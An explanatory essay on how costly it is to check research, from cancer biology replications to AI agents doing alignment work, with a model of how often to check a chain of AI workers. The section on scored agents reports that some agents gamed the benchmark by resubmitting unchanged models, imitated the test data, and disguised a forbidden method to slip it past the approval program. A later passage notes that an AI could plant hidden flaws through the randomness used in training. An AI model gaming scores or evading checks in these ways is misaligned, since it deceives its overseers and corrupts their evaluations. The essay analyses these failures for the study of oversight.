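The most detailed record of what replication costs in a laboratory comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020. In October 2013 the non-profit Center for Open Science (2013) announced $1.3 million to repeat experiments from 50 high-impact cancer papers, or $26,000 per paper. Grens reported in The Scientist that the expected cost per study later rose from $25,000–35,000 to about $40,000, and that the organisers reduced their target to 37 papers.

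Errington and colleagues report that the team selected 193 experiments from 53 papers and completed 50 from 23. The final cost was about $53,000 per experiment. At that price, the 50 experiments cost about $2.65 million in total, or $115,000 for each of the 23 papers, more than four times the original allowance. By comparison, a review costs $500 if the reviewer spends five hours on the paper at $100 an hour.

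Larger samples explain little of this expense. For experiments on animals, the replications called for 30 animals on average, compared with 24 in the originals. Much of the difficulty lay in finding out what the original scientists had done:

- None of the 193 experiments had a description complete enough for the team to repeat it without asking the authors for details. Papers left out such things as how many cells to inject into each mouse.
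- The original data were public for only four experiments. For 68% of the experiments, the team got no data even after asking.
- The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For 32% they were no help at all or didn't reply.
- The team needed cells, mice or other materials that nobody sold for 136 experiments, and the authors offered to share them for 94.

Materials that were offered didn't always arrive. In one case the authors agreed to send a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but more than a year later the institutions still hadn't completed the legal agreement. The replicators remade the plasmid themselves, which added time and cost.

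Journal reviewers approved the plans for 87 experiments before work began, and the team started 76 of them. Two-thirds of those didn't work as planned and needed changes, which the team could fully make in only 41% of cases. For one brain tumour experiment, at least 80% of the cells had to take up a particular gene before the main test could start. The team tried new cells, new plasmids and the original authors' suggestions, but never reached 80%, so they gave up without testing the finding.

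The whole process took 197 weeks on average, or nearly four years. Designing the replication took 30 weeks, peer review of the design 19, preparation 12, the experiments 90, analysis and writing 24, and peer review of the results 22. More than half the time was spent on work other than the experiments.

*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (2021) reports discouraging results from the 50 experiments, which tested 158 effects. For positive effects that the original papers reported as numbers, the median effect was 85% smaller in the replications. The project judged success by several methods, five of which worked for both positive effects and null effects (those where the original paper found no effect). Overall, 46% of effects replicated by a majority of those five methods, including 40% of the positive effects and 80% of the null effects.

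Some of the other findings were probably false. If the replications had been statistically consistent with the originals, about 87% of the positive effects would have reached significance again, but only 43% did. However, the replications were small, with a median sample of about 12 for the positive effects, compared with about 9 in the originals. The required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting an effect 85% smaller with the same power takes about 44 times as many subjects. The replications were therefore often too small to distinguish a much weaker effect from none, although a drug developer might lose interest in either case.

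The sample may also be unrepresentative, because the experiments the team finished were presumably easier to repeat than the 143 it didn't finish.

### Cheaper replications in Brazil

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative spent far less by choosing common, fairly simple methods. It picked 60 experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers, each using one of three standard techniques, such as a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. Three laboratories were to repeat each experiment. In eLife's *How replicable is biomedical science in Brazil?*, the organisers put the total budget at about 1.2 million reais, or $208,000.

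The laboratories produced data for 143 replications of 56 experiments. Dividing the budget by 143 gives about $1,450 per replication, less than a thirtieth of the American figure. This makes the Brazilian project look cheaper than it was if, as seems likely, the budget left out the salaries of scientists whom the laboratories already employed. The experiments were also much simpler than growing human tumours in mice.

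A committee that couldn't see the results then examined how each laboratory had done the work and rejected nearly a third of the replications for problems such as departures from the plan or missing records. That left 97 valid replications of 47 experiments, at about $2,100 per replication or $4,400 per experiment.

Success rates ranged from 15% to 45%, depending on which of five criteria the organisers used. The organisers also found large differences between laboratories repeating the same experiment, although none knew the original result or had any reason to want a particular answer. They suspect that much of the disagreement came from the technical difficulty of the methods. If so, a single failed replication is weak evidence against a finding, but repeating an experiment in several laboratories multiplies the cost. With hindsight, they would have chosen fewer experiments and repeated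 each one five or six times.

### What SCORE's replications found

In the social sciences, replicators can often recruit volunteers online or find a suitable dataset, so replications are easier to finish. Tyner and colleagues report that SCORE's researchers started replications of 198 papers and completed 164, compared with 23 of 53 in cancer biology. SCORE's researchers obtained a significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers.

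The replications had a median sample size of 545, compared with 206 in the original studies. If cost is proportional to sample size, r is about 2.6. But the median effect, measured as a correlation (how closely two things go together, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly), fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one, but smaller effects are easier to miss. If the true correlation is only 0.10, a study with 545 people has about a 65% chance of a significant result, by the usual approximation. Reaching 90% would take about 1,050 people, five times the median sample in the original studies. Some of SCORE's failed replications may therefore have missed real effects that were smaller than the replications were planned to detect.

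Replication also doesn't always require a new experiment. For 66 of the 164 papers, the researchers tested the claim on existing data that the original authors hadn't used, such as a later round of the same survey. The success rate was 51.4% for these papers and 47.8% for those with newly collected data. Researchers who can use existing data avoid the cost of collecting it, which is usually the largest expense. This isn't possible for a new drug that only one laboratory has tested.

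Even after paying for a replication, scientists may disagree about whether it succeeded. Tyner and colleagues compared 13 ways of deciding, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the original and new data, which favours the original finding because its positive result is included in the total. A finding that replicates may still be wrong, because two experiments that use the same faulty questionnaire can produce the same wrong result.

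### Findings that are cheap to check

Some scientific results are much easier to check than these. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues, in *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, used a machine-learning model to pick out promising molecules from a library of about 6,000 existing compounds. They tested 99 of the model's top choices on bacteria, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. To test each compound, they mixed it with bacteria, waited, and measured how cloudy the liquid became. Another laboratory that has the compound can repeat this in about a day.

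The check is cheap because the claim is narrow. "This compound stops these bacteria from growing in a dish" needs only one clear demonstration, while finding the compound may take a search through thousands. The effect is also large enough to see without testing hundreds of dishes. Chemists and engineers make many claims of this kind, and for those r can be far below 1.

But people usually care about a broader claim, that the compound cures infected patients without harming them. Checking this requires clinical trials, which take years and cost far more than the original search. We therefore can't infer r for the cure from a low r for the test in a dish.

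A program can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one in seconds, and the organisers of prediction contests do this. But measuring a structure by experiment can take months or longer. If nobody has measured a protein's structure, researchers can check a prediction only by doing that experiment or by testing something that follows from the predicted shape, such as whether a particular molecule sticks to the protein.

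### What automated laboratories change

Robots can lower the cost of a test when the same steps must be repeated many times. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next ones. The companies reported that making the protein cost 40% less than with the best earlier method.

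That 40% is a saving on the protein, so it doesn't show how much cheaper each test became. But few laboratories could have tested 36,000 mixtures by hand. The protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much each mixture has produced from the light, but most proteins don't glow. OpenAI acknowledged that it had shown the improvement for only one protein and one production system, and that people still had to do some of the laboratory work.

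The machines also have to interpret their measurements correctly, and researchers have disputed whether one system did. In 2023 a team led from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that its robotic "A-Lab" had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted, in 17 days of continuous work. Software identified each product from the pattern of X-rays it scattered. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, checked the products by hand and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the software had misread many patterns, and that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but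 defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

If the critics are right, the A-Lab cut the cost of making a sample much more than the cost of reliably identifying it. The software was fast, but specialists had to find its false acceptances by hand.

Robots would also have sped up the cancer project only modestly. The experiments took 90 of the average replication's 197 weeks, so even if robots had done them instantly, a replication would still have taken 107 weeks, making the process about 1.8 times as fast. Most of the remaining time went on designing the replications, writing them up and getting them through peer review. Someone would also have had to specify how many cells the robot should inject, and the original papers often didn't include that.

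## How hard is it to check AI research done by AI?

Machine-learning experiments run on computers, which removes many of the obstacles the cancer biologists faced. Nobody has to ship a plasmid or find out how many cells went into each mouse. If researchers release their code and data, anyone with suitable hardware can rerun the experiment and see the score. But papers also make claims about why a method works or whether it will work on larger models, and rerunning the same code doesn't test those claims.

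Suppose an AI worker tries to make a small language model less *sycophantic*, meaning less likely to agree with users who are wrong. The worker adds 5,000 examples of polite disagreement to the training data, and the model now wrongly agrees on 30% of test questions instead of 40%. Anyone who has the trained model can check the 30% in a few minutes.

To find out whether the disagreement examples made the difference, a checker has to train the model again with 5,000 ordinary examples. Training involves random choices, so a careful checker would train each of the two versions perhaps three times, for six runs in total. If the original work took one run, r is about 6.

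Testing the method at a larger scale can take far more computing. The computing needed to train a model from scratch is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the amount of training text. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, takes about 100 times the computing.

### Scores, empirical claims and choices of direction

The intermediate results of AI research fall into three groups:

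- A *score on a fixed measure*, such as "the model gives in on 30% of these questions". Once the test exists, r is usually far below 1.
- An *empirical claim*, such as "training on disagreement makes models less sycophantic". New experiments can test it, but they may cost as much as the original work or more.
- A *choice of question or concept*, such as the decision to treat giving in to users as a kind of dishonesty and to study it first. No experiment can settle at the time whether this was a good choice. Its worth shows only later, when people find out whether the work that followed was useful.

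A score can mislead if it is the best of many. Suppose a model's test score varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Someone who tests the model 20 times and reports the best result will overstate its score by 3.7 points on average. One fresh test of the model removes the bias, but the checker has to know there were 20 attempts.

### Agents with a score to improve

Anthropic has tested AI agents on research where a score measures success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures of language models to fix, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and send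 the model to a separate program for scoring. All five could see each other's scores and reuse each other's code.

The program used three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark it calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Going from 60% to 70%, for example, is a quarter of the possible improvement. The program then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent couldn't win by ignoring a benchmark. It also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

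It was harder to check whether a better score meant better behaviour. A high score was evidence of this only because several different tests agreed. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, and for all ten failures the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only a single benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over to other tests.

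For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost about $130, at about $4 an hour each and excluding the GPUs, while one human idea could cost up to $1,200 at $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

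They also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. That is less surprising when an attempt takes half an hour, because an agent can quickly drop a poor starting idea.

A monitoring model reviewed the records of 1,601 attempts by agents and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden method to get it past the program that approved their code. The 2.4% counts only cheating that the monitor caught, and its catch rate is unknown.

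### Agents with an open question

Another experiment with the same model was much less successful. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data.

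Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude and a separate GPU budget to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on a six-point scale. They gave the personas paper a 2 ("reject") and the detection paper a 1 ("strong reject").

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU systems and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

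The agents ran into trouble when they first tested those hypotheses. They dropped ambitious ideas after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways to detect changed data, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it had been looking for didn't exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this inference a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

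Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same problems, although that agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The evidence is still thin. It covers two research questions, and the graders had already answered those questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Several of the researchers had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without limit, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

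Grading was expensive too. Experts took days to grade each paper, which is why there were only two. If a review takes two eight-hour days at $150 an hour, it costs $2,400, while Claude cost roughly $1,000 to $1,200 per main run. That gives an r of about 2, or somewhat less with GPU costs included.

### Does checkability explain the difference?

Both main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the results. But the tasks differed in several ways at once.

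| | Fixing known failures | Answering open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the measure of success | People, in advance | Nobody; the agent had to decide what evidence would count |
| Feedback during the work | A score for each method | Written reviews from AI systems |
| Attempts | About 150 per failure | A few approaches per paper |
| Standard for success | Better than the untrained model and untested human ideas | Good enough for a leading conference |
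| Outcome | Improvement on all ten failures | Both papers rejected |

A score probably helped, because an agent could use it to see which of two methods was better. The agents with open questions had AI reviewers who raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and in fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own review program never recommended acceptance. But the reviews mixed fatal problems with minor ones. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims.

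The AI reviews are weak evidence of how well AI checks research, though. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects every paper would have done just as well.

The difference in standards may matter as much as the feedback. Anthropic's agents mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one earlier approach by having the model learn from its own better answers. A conference might also have rejected many of those methods, even though they worked.

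To separate these explanations, researchers could score detectors on datasets known to have changed or stayed the same, then test whether agents given that score do better than agents without it. Without such a test, ease of checking is a plausible reason for the difference, but how much it matters is unclear.

### What it costs to grade a reproduction

Experts can make a large piece of research easier to grade by dividing the grading into small questions beforehand. OpenAI did this for *PaperBench* (2025), in which agents had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, writing the code from scratch. With help from the papers' authors, the team wrote rubrics with 8,316 items in total, about 416 per paper. For a typical item, a grader might check whether the code implements a certain step or whether a result matches the paper's.

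Writing a rubric took an expert several days. Grading one attempt by hand then took tens of hours, so OpenAI built an AI judge that did it for about $66. The judge agreed fairly well with human graders, with an F1 score of 0.83 out of 1. One of OpenAI's agents cost about $400 per attempt, so r, the cost of checking divided by the cost of producing, was about 0.17 with the AI judge. With an expert who takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, r would have been 5. Neither ratio includes the cost of writing the rubric.

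The best agent in the original tests reproduced 21% of the work, as measured by the rubrics. On a subset of three papers, doctoral-level researchers reached 41% after 48 hours, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1. Those models are out of date, and Kirgis and colleagues report that agents now reproduce published research far better than two years ago.

Progress has been clearest where the agent receives the original code and data. *CORE-Bench* (2024) tests whether agents can get the code to run and answer questions about the results. The best early agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 78% from the automatic grader and 95% after people corrected the grader's mistakes. The grader had rejected about one correct answer in six.

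Developers of AI research systems don't always release what a checker would need. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems and found that 83% came with code. Only 38% came with the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or the detailed records needed to reproduce a particular run. The same share had any reported method for checking that their results were new. The 24 systems are a small selection, and the people classifying them agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files.

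### Ideas that lose their appeal when tested

A rubric works for a reproduction because the finished paper shows what the result should be. A new idea has no known result to check against, and expert opinion is a poor substitute for testing it.

In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, specialists in language processing rated research proposals written by an AI system as more novel than those written by people, without knowing which were which. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned proposals. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on a proposal and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind.

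Ratings of the AI ideas fell more than ratings of the human ones for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall merit. The AI ideas lost their earlier advantage, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. The study covered only one research field and used a model from 2024, so newer systems may well do better. But the result also shows a weakness in the check, because the original reviewers had overrated the AI proposals in particular.

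The more reliable check, carrying out the idea, takes far longer than producing it. If a model writes a proposal in five minutes and testing it takes 100 hours, r is 1,200. One attempt may still fail because of how somebody carried out the idea, and a successful paper doesn't show whether the topic will matter in five years.

### Leike's case that alignment research is easy to evaluate

*Alignment research* is work on making AI systems do what people intend. If AI could do most of this research and people could check the results with little effort, safety work might keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe.

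Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, defended this plan in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) by arguing that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, and probably in alignment research too. Part of the support is the belief that P ≠ NP, although, as Wentworth objected, that concerns only problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. The more relevant evidence is from NeurIPS. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate, and four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours, so r is about 0.012. Yet when two of the conference's committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of decisions.

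Much of that agreement could arise by chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the two would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly because both would reject so many. Disagreement on 23% of papers means that each committee accepts about 11.5% that the other rejects, which is nearly half of its acceptances. Kirgis and colleagues point out the same problem. The reviews are informative, but a 12-hour check of this kind doesn't reliably separate good papers from slightly worse ones, and two committees can agree on a paper that is wrong.

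Leike also argues that if people can't recognise good alignment research, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, so the difficulty would affect human research just as badly. One of Leike's reasons for caution is that a malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it.

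### Carlsmith's division

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith partly answered Leike's second argument. He wrote that people evaluate research using evidence about both the output and the process that produced it. Readers of a colleague's paper often have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They may have less reason to think this of an AI system, and would then have to rely more on the paper itself.

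Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it, and the categories are close to the three groups above. "Number-go-up" work improves a fixed measure. "Normal science" can be tested by experiment or checked by mathematics. "Conceptual research" can't be tested in either way, so evaluators have to rely mainly on thinking and arguing about it. Examples include philosophy, long-range forecasting, and proposals for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet. The classification depends on whether a test is available when somebody has to decide. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because it made predictions that people could test.

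Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking empirical alignment research, because science has a good record of sorting out empirical questions and experiments on AI models are unusually fast. Conceptual research has a much weaker record, and some disagreements persist for decades. Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve the checks for conceptual work.

In one such experiment, an AI system would work on string theory questions that had recently been answered in results it had never seen. Physicists from other fields would try to judge its work with various kinds of AI help, and researchers would compare their verdicts with the known results to see which kinds of help worked. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure how many people find them. Or they could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones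 that people can still check, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on problems that people can't check.

In the online discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith agreed that ordinary science also involves conceptual thinking, so companies have a commercial reason to make AI good at it. That makes AI more likely to produce useful ideas, but it doesn't provide a way to check ideas that nobody can test yet.

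### The objection from undetected errors

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute doubt that the empirical part of the research is so safe to hand over to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even experiments that look routine require judgements that people make badly. For instance, a team can measure how often a model lies in a test, but it then has to judge what the result implies about a more capable model that could do serious harm, and it can't check that judgement by releasing the model.

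Somebody also has to combine many such results into one verdict on whether the next model is safe. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that it is. The chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if the errors would all come from the same mistaken assumption. A verdict that wrongly treats the errors as independent could therefore be far too confident, even if each study is sound within its stated uncertainty.

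Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make this worse even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that people notice and leave the rest. AI systems can also make mistakes that human colleagues rarely would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the experiment to the model being tested. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same mistakes.

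Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had benchmarks, and they acknowledge that their success may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Leike's ratio of 0.012 may therefore be roughly right for a quick judgement of a paper, but the effort needed to reach a reliable verdict on a model's safety remains unknown. Carlsmith's division between empirical and conceptual research helps locate the problem, but an empirical project can still depend on a conceptual judgement at the end.

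### Checking whether people understand the work

The amount of work also limits how closely people can examine it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studies code changes at 224 organisations with public AI projects. It compares early 2024, before AI coding agents were common, with late 2025 to mid-2026.

The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end. The share of changes reviewed by another person stayed at about 80% for changes with no detected AI use. It was usually somewhat lower for changes with detected AI use, but that gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For 42 accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, though it was about 40% among projects active throughout.

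Human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with detected AI use and to 46% for other changes. Contributors were submitting nearly three times as much code, so the total number of comments per contributor probably stayed about the same or rose slightly. Reviewers seem to have spread a similar amount of attention over far more code, as they did at the company that doubled its output. But comments are only a rough measure of attention, and public projects may differ from private work at the leading AI companies.

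Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. An independent auditor chooses an experiment or a change to a system, studies it, and calls in the team at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the team explains, without help from AI, what it did, why, and how the results came about. If nobody can explain an important part, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until somebody can.

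Auditing a random sample of projects takes less work than auditing all of them. If the team would fail on a share f of its projects, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If f is 5%, 17 audits have a 42% chance of finding none, and it takes 90 to reach a 99% chance of finding one. Finding no failures is therefore much stronger evidence against widespread ignorance than against occasional gaps.

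No AI company has tried these audits yet, so their cost and the share of problems they would catch are unknown. Auditors would need expert knowledge and long-term access to a company's internal work, so each audit would cost more than the meeting alone. A team can also understand an experiment fully and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The audits don't require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because researchers often can't.

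## How often should a chain of AI workers be checked, and at what cost?

Suppose a chain has a hundred AI workers. Checking after every worker catches any mistake immediately but requires a hundred checks. If the only check comes at the end and fails, the workers have to redo the whole project. The interval that minimizes the total work of checking and redoing usually lies in between, and a short calculation can find it.

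### The cost of a checked segment

Each step costs g and goes wrong with probability p, without any sign that it has. After each segment of k steps, someone runs a check that costs v. The calculation assumes a perfect check, which rejects a segment if and only if it contains a mistake. When a segment fails, the workers redo all k steps from the last checkpoint, and checking them again costs another v.

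The chance that all k steps are right is (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1% and k is 10, this is about 0.904, so the segment takes 1/0.904, or about 1.106, attempts on average. Each attempt costs kg + v. Multiplying by the average number of attempts and dividing by k gives the average cost of a finished step:

C(k) = (g + v/k) / (1 − p)ᵏ

A longer segment lowers the checking cost per step, v/k, but it is more likely to contain a mistake, and each failure wastes more work.

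### Finding the best interval

Let r = v/g, as before, and let λ = −ln(1 − p). When p is small, λ is almost equal to it (0.01005 for a p of 1%). The cost per step is then g(1 + r/k)e^(λk). Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives

1/(k + r) − 1/k + λ = 0, or k² + rk = r/λ.

The positive solution is

k* = (−r + √(r² + 4r/λ)) / 2.

When r is small compared with 1/p, k* is close to √(r/p). Checks should therefore come half as often if each one costs four times as much, or if the workers make a quarter as many mistakes.

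When checks are very expensive, the optimal segment length k* approaches 1/λ but never exceeds it. With a 1% error rate, this limit is about 99 steps. A segment of that length has a 37% chance of passing, and a longer one would add more to the cost of repeated attempts than it would save on checks.

Checking every step beats checking every second step when r is below 2p/(1 − 2p), which is roughly 2p for small p. With a 1% error rate, a check that costs less than about 2% of a step is worth running after every step.

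### A hundred steps with a 1% error rate

The table applies the formula to 100 steps, with costs in units of g, so flawless work without checks would cost 100. Each interval is the best one that divides 100 evenly. Without that restriction, the formula gives about 27 steps for r = 10 and about 62 for r = 100.

| r | Best interval | Total at that interval | Total with only a final check | Total with a check after every step |
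|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 step | 102 | 273 | 102 |
| 1 | 10 steps | 122 | 276 | 202 |
| 10 | 25 steps | 180 | 301 | 1,111 |
| 100 | 50 steps | 496 | 546 | 10,202 |

Checkpoints save the most when checking takes little work. Compared with a single final check, they reduce the total by 63% when r is 0.01, but by only 9% when r is 100. In the latter case, checks account for about two-thirds of the total of 496.

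In this table, checking too often wastes more than checking too rarely, but that depends on the error rate. If p were 5%, only 0.6% of 100-step runs would be flawless, so with a single final check the workers would need about 169 complete runs on average to get a flawless one.

A rough estimate of the error rate, p, is good enough for choosing how often to check. When r is 1, checking every 5 steps costs 126 and checking every 20 costs 128, compared with 122 at the best interval. The best interval depends roughly on the square root of p, so an estimate of p that is four times too high makes the interval about half as long as it should be.

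### When generation is almost free

If g is negligible, the best interval is 1/λ steps and the cost per step is eλv, where e is about 2.718. At a 1% error rate, each step costs 2.7% as much as a check. Halving the error rate halves the cost per step, because a segment can be twice as long and still have the same chance of passing.

Reliability matters less when checks are cheap, because the extra cost of checking and redoing work is then about 2√(λr) times g per step. Halving the error rate therefore reduces that extra cost by only 29%.

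Suppose a step costs $1, an expert check costs $500 and the chain has many hundreds of steps. With a 1% error rate, each finished step costs about $16. A model with half the error rate and the same price per step lowers this to about $9. Even at $4 per step, the more reliable model brings the cost of each finished step to only about $15. A company that relies on expensive human checks can therefore afford to pay several times as much for a somewhat more reliable model.

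### Verified checkpoints in long computations

Engineers who run large scientific simulations have a similar problem. Cosmic radiation, for instance, can flip a bit in a processor's memory, and the program carries on with a wrong number. Engineers call this a *silent error*, as opposed to a crash, which is immediately obvious.

One remedy is to verify the state of the computation at regular intervals and save it only if it passes. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, calculated the best amount of work between verified checkpoints. If verification takes time V, saving takes time C and silent errors strike at rate λ, it is approximately

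W* = √((V + C)/λ).

If verifying and saving together take ten minutes and a silent error occurs every 100 hours on average, the best interval is about 4.1 hours, and protection adds roughly 8% to the running time. The formula is the same as √(r/p) except that it includes the time spent saving. For AI workers, saving often means copying a folder, so the saving time, C, is close to zero.

With crashes alone, the classical formula for the interval is √(2C/λ), where C is the overhead and λ is the error rate. A crash stops the work at once and wastes half a segment on average, but a silent error wastes the whole segment because the computer keeps working until the next verification. For the same overhead and error rate, the interval should therefore be shorter for silent errors by a factor of √2, or about 1.4.

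*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes how the crash formula performed during the training of a language model on 504 GPUs. In one phase, the interval between saves was 81.5 minutes, or 1.4 times the theoretical optimum. Saving and lost work took 1.82% of the time, compared with a theoretical minimum of 1.72%. This supports the point that a moderately wrong interval does little harm.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derived the formula for k* for AI agents and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. The model had to perform 16 arithmetic steps, each using the previous answer, and it made a mistake in about 4.9% of them. A program checked the results perfectly, and they set the cost of a check at 1, 4 or 16 times that of a step. Of the intervals they tested, those with the lowest total cost were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted. When a check cost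 the same as a step and was done every four steps, they predicted a total cost equal to 24.4 steps and measured 24.2.

This is good evidence that the formula works when its assumptions roughly hold, but arithmetic suits it unusually well. Every answer is either right or wrong, and a program can verify several steps at once by combining them into a single calculation, which few research projects allow.

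### Saving more often than checking

A checkpoint combines a check with a saved state, but the two can be done separately. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) describes a method in which the computer can save several times between verifications. If a verification fails, the computer tests the earlier saves until it finds a good one and redoes only the work after that.

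AI workers can save every version of their files at almost no cost, but finding the last good version requires more checks. If r is 1 and a ten-step segment fails, a binary search through the saved versions takes three or four checks and saves about five steps on average, so there is little gain. If r is 10 and the segment has 25 steps, the search takes four or five checks and costs more than redoing the segment.

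Aupy and colleagues likewise found that the method helps only when saving takes much less time than verifying, and that even then verification accounts for most of the lost time. In one of their examples, verifying took 100 seconds and saving took 6, and it was best to verify once every three saves.

### Waiting for a check or going on

A check that takes a reviewer only an hour may still not be finished until the next day if the reviewer can't start it right away. Meanwhile, the next workers can wait for the result, or they can start on the next segment and discard their work if the check fails.

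Suppose a step takes one hour, a check takes five hours, the error rate is 1% and a check follows every ten steps. If the workers wait for each check, 100 steps take about 166 hours on average. If they keep working during checks, the same steps take about 121 hours, because a passed check no longer delays them and a failed one sends them back no later than if they had waited. This saves 45 hours but means discarding about five extra steps, which were done while a check that later failed was still running.

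The choice depends on how much the saved time is worth. Let P = (1 − p)ᵏ be the chance that the segment passes, m the number of steps that workers can do during the check, and w the value of finishing one step-time sooner. Going on saves m step-times when the segment passes and wastes mg when it fails. It is therefore worthwhile when P × m × w is greater than (1 − P) × m × g, which simplifies to

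w/g > (1 − P)/P.

The length of a check doesn't affect whether the workers should wait for its result. With a 1% error rate per step and ten-step segments, they should continue without waiting if finishing an hour sooner is worth more than about 11% of the cost of a step. With 50-step segments, the threshold rises to 65%. Waiting is better when failure is likely, generation is expensive and finishing sooner is worth little.

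In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which AI agents keep working while checks run in the background. On three sets of tasks, this reduced the average time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49% compared with waiting for the checks. The system lets agents work ahead only until the current check finishes, and users can also limit how much they spend on work that may be discarded. That spending includes any checks the agents have started on later steps, which the simple condition above leaves out.

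Checks should be less frequent if workers wait for the results, because the delay makes every check take longer. If workers continue in the meantime, the delay wastes time only after a mistake, so the best interval barely changes. Aupy and colleagues proved a similar result for errors that are detected late. The delay increases the time lost to each error, but the best interval between saves stays the same as long as the older saves are still available.

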